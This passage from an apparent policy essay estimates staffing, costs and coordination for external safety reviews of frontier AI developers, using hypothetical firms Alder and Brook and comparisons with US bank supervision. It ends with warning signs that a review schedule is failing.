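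If reviewers published within two weeks instead of a month, the gap could be 3.1 months, which would save about 36 person-weeks a year at Alder alone.

Without an embedded team, the total falls by more than half, even if reviewers do six targeted reviews a year instead of two, each covering internal deployment. But reviewers would learn of problems later. They would probably have discovered the September "trial" after about a month instead of three days, and they would see each flagship only after training, which Apollo Research considers too late for some problems. Full reviewers would also have to gather more of the evidence themselves, which would reduce the saving. If each full review took 72 person-weeks instead of 48, the schedule would need about five people.

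Brook changes too slowly to justify an embedded team, so that is the first thing to cut. Its full reviews take only half as much work because the company is smaller, but they still happen every six months. With two material changes a year, Brook would have two or three alarms, about four in ten of them false. Its security reviews also stay at one every three months, but could drop to two a year once Brook has fixed its weaknesses.

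At $1 million per person, Brook's schedule costs about 0.08% of its revenue, compared with 0.02% for Alder. A fee based on revenue would spread the cost more fairly than charging each developer for its own reviews.

### The shortage of evaluators

Reviewing five developers on Alder's schedule would take about 46 full-time people. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, including managers and support staff, and they also do research and build new tests. If only two developers had embedded teams and the other three had the rest of the schedule, the total would be about 30 people, which is still most of an organisation the size of METR.

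Money is becoming less of a constraint. METR received about $17 million of a larger grant in October 2024 (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR (2025) said in its November progress report that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. It then raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for Alder's schedule for almost eight years, although METR plans to spend it on many other projects too.

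Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest much more, a combined total of at least $2 billion over five years, or at least $400 million a year. At $1 million per person, that would cover more than 40 schedules like Alder's. But the money is for building evaluation capacity in general, so not all of it would pay for reviewers.

It also comes partly from the company under review. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly but would prefer pooled or government funding. No such fund exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives it another reason to keep Anthropic happy. METR states on its website that it does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. That removes one source of pressure, although METR still relies on developers for access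 and free use of their models.

Hiring is the harder problem. METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the need for excellent new researchers and engineers the main constraint on METR's work, and also blamed rapidly rising pay at AI companies. METR's own salaries are high for a nonprofit. Its undated job advertisement, *Head of People*, offered $275,000 to $315,000 for a non-technical management role. Good evaluators could probably earn far more at the companies they review.

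Bank supervision uses many more people. Correia and colleagues cite estimates of more than 3,000 full-time examiners at the OCC and more than 2,300 at the Federal Reserve. These examiners cover thousands of banks, so a single large bank is a fairer comparison. JPMorgan had about 105 resident examiners from the two agencies in 2012, more than 11 times as many people as Alder's whole schedule uses.

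The number of evaluators could grow quickly if Accenture trains its own staff, but new evaluators will need supervision at first. An overseer that can't fill every post should place embedded teams only at the developers that change fastest, and keep the six-month full reviews for every developer. Full reviews take less than a quarter of the effort in Alder's schedule, and they are the only part of it designed to search the whole company.

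### Several overseers at one developer

Alder would answer to several overseers, including the EU's AI Office and the state authorities. Real developers also invite several evaluators. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has four assessors and has set out how it handles disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

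If three overseers each did their own full, targeted and triggered reviews of Alder, they would need 432 person-weeks instead of 144. Alder's engineers would answer many of the same questions three times. One overseer could also approve a model that another had restricted, or tell Alder to delete private data that another wanted as evidence.

Three rules would prevent most of these conflicts. The overseers should share one calendar and one list of open findings. A restriction should stay in place until the overseer that ordered it lifts it, even if another overseer is satisfied. Alder should store disputed evidence securely until the overseers agree on what to do with it.

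US bank supervisors save work by taking turns examining state-chartered banks. Federal examiners lead one examination, state examiners lead the next, and each side accepts the other's results. According to the FDIC manual that Correia and colleagues quote, supervisors can alternate only for banks rated 1 or 2, and for banks rated 3 that are stable or improving and show no worrying trends. Federal examiners lead more often as a bank weakens. State examiners lead 40% of all examinations, but only 13% of those in the last year before a bank fails.

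Under similar conditions, neither Alder nor Brook would qualify. Brook has a serious finding open, and Alder is more like a bank with at least $10 billion in assets. Banks of that size have joint or continuous examinations instead of alternating ones.

A joint review is therefore the better model for Alder. Staff from the AI Office and a US regulator could form one team, with the AI Office leading in January and the US regulator in July. The team would write one account of the facts, and each regulator would decide what its own law required. No US regulator has the power to examine Alder today, so Congress or a state would first have to create one that does.

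Joint reviews would also make it harder for Alder to save a risky change for the more lenient regulator, as it could if the regulators took turns. Federal bank examiners are stricter than state ones, so when they alternate, a bank's treatment can depend on whose turn it is. Each regulator should also keep the right to investigate alone, because having to get another agency's permission delayed the FDIC at Washington Mutual.

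Overseers could also review several developers in one exercise, as METR did with four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR gave each company a private report and then published the overall results. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of the companies' release dates. Several regulators could use the results of one such exercise instead of each running its own.

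However, sharing may leave everyone relying on the same few experts. METR evaluates the developers, and it already works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If three overseers all depend on METR's tests, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate judgements. Each full review should therefore include some people from an organisation that did not work on the last one.

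### Signs that a schedule is failing

A schedule can look sound on paper and still stop working. The overseers should check for these signs at least once a year:

- Reviewers postpone full reviews more than once, especially to make room for the developer's product launches.
- Triggers never fire. If alarms come at random and average five a year, the chance of none in six months is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. The chance of none in a year is below 1%.
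- Most alarms are false, and staff have stopped investigating them properly.
- Findings reappear after reviewers have closed them.
- Full reviews keep discovering changes that the signals and the embedded team missed. At Alder, one a year would be normal, but three would mean that the triggers need work.
- Reviewers spend more hours at the company but record fewer serious findings, as happened at Washington Mutual.
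- The delay between the date of the evidence and publication keeps growing.
- Embedded evaluators learn about important changes from the news.
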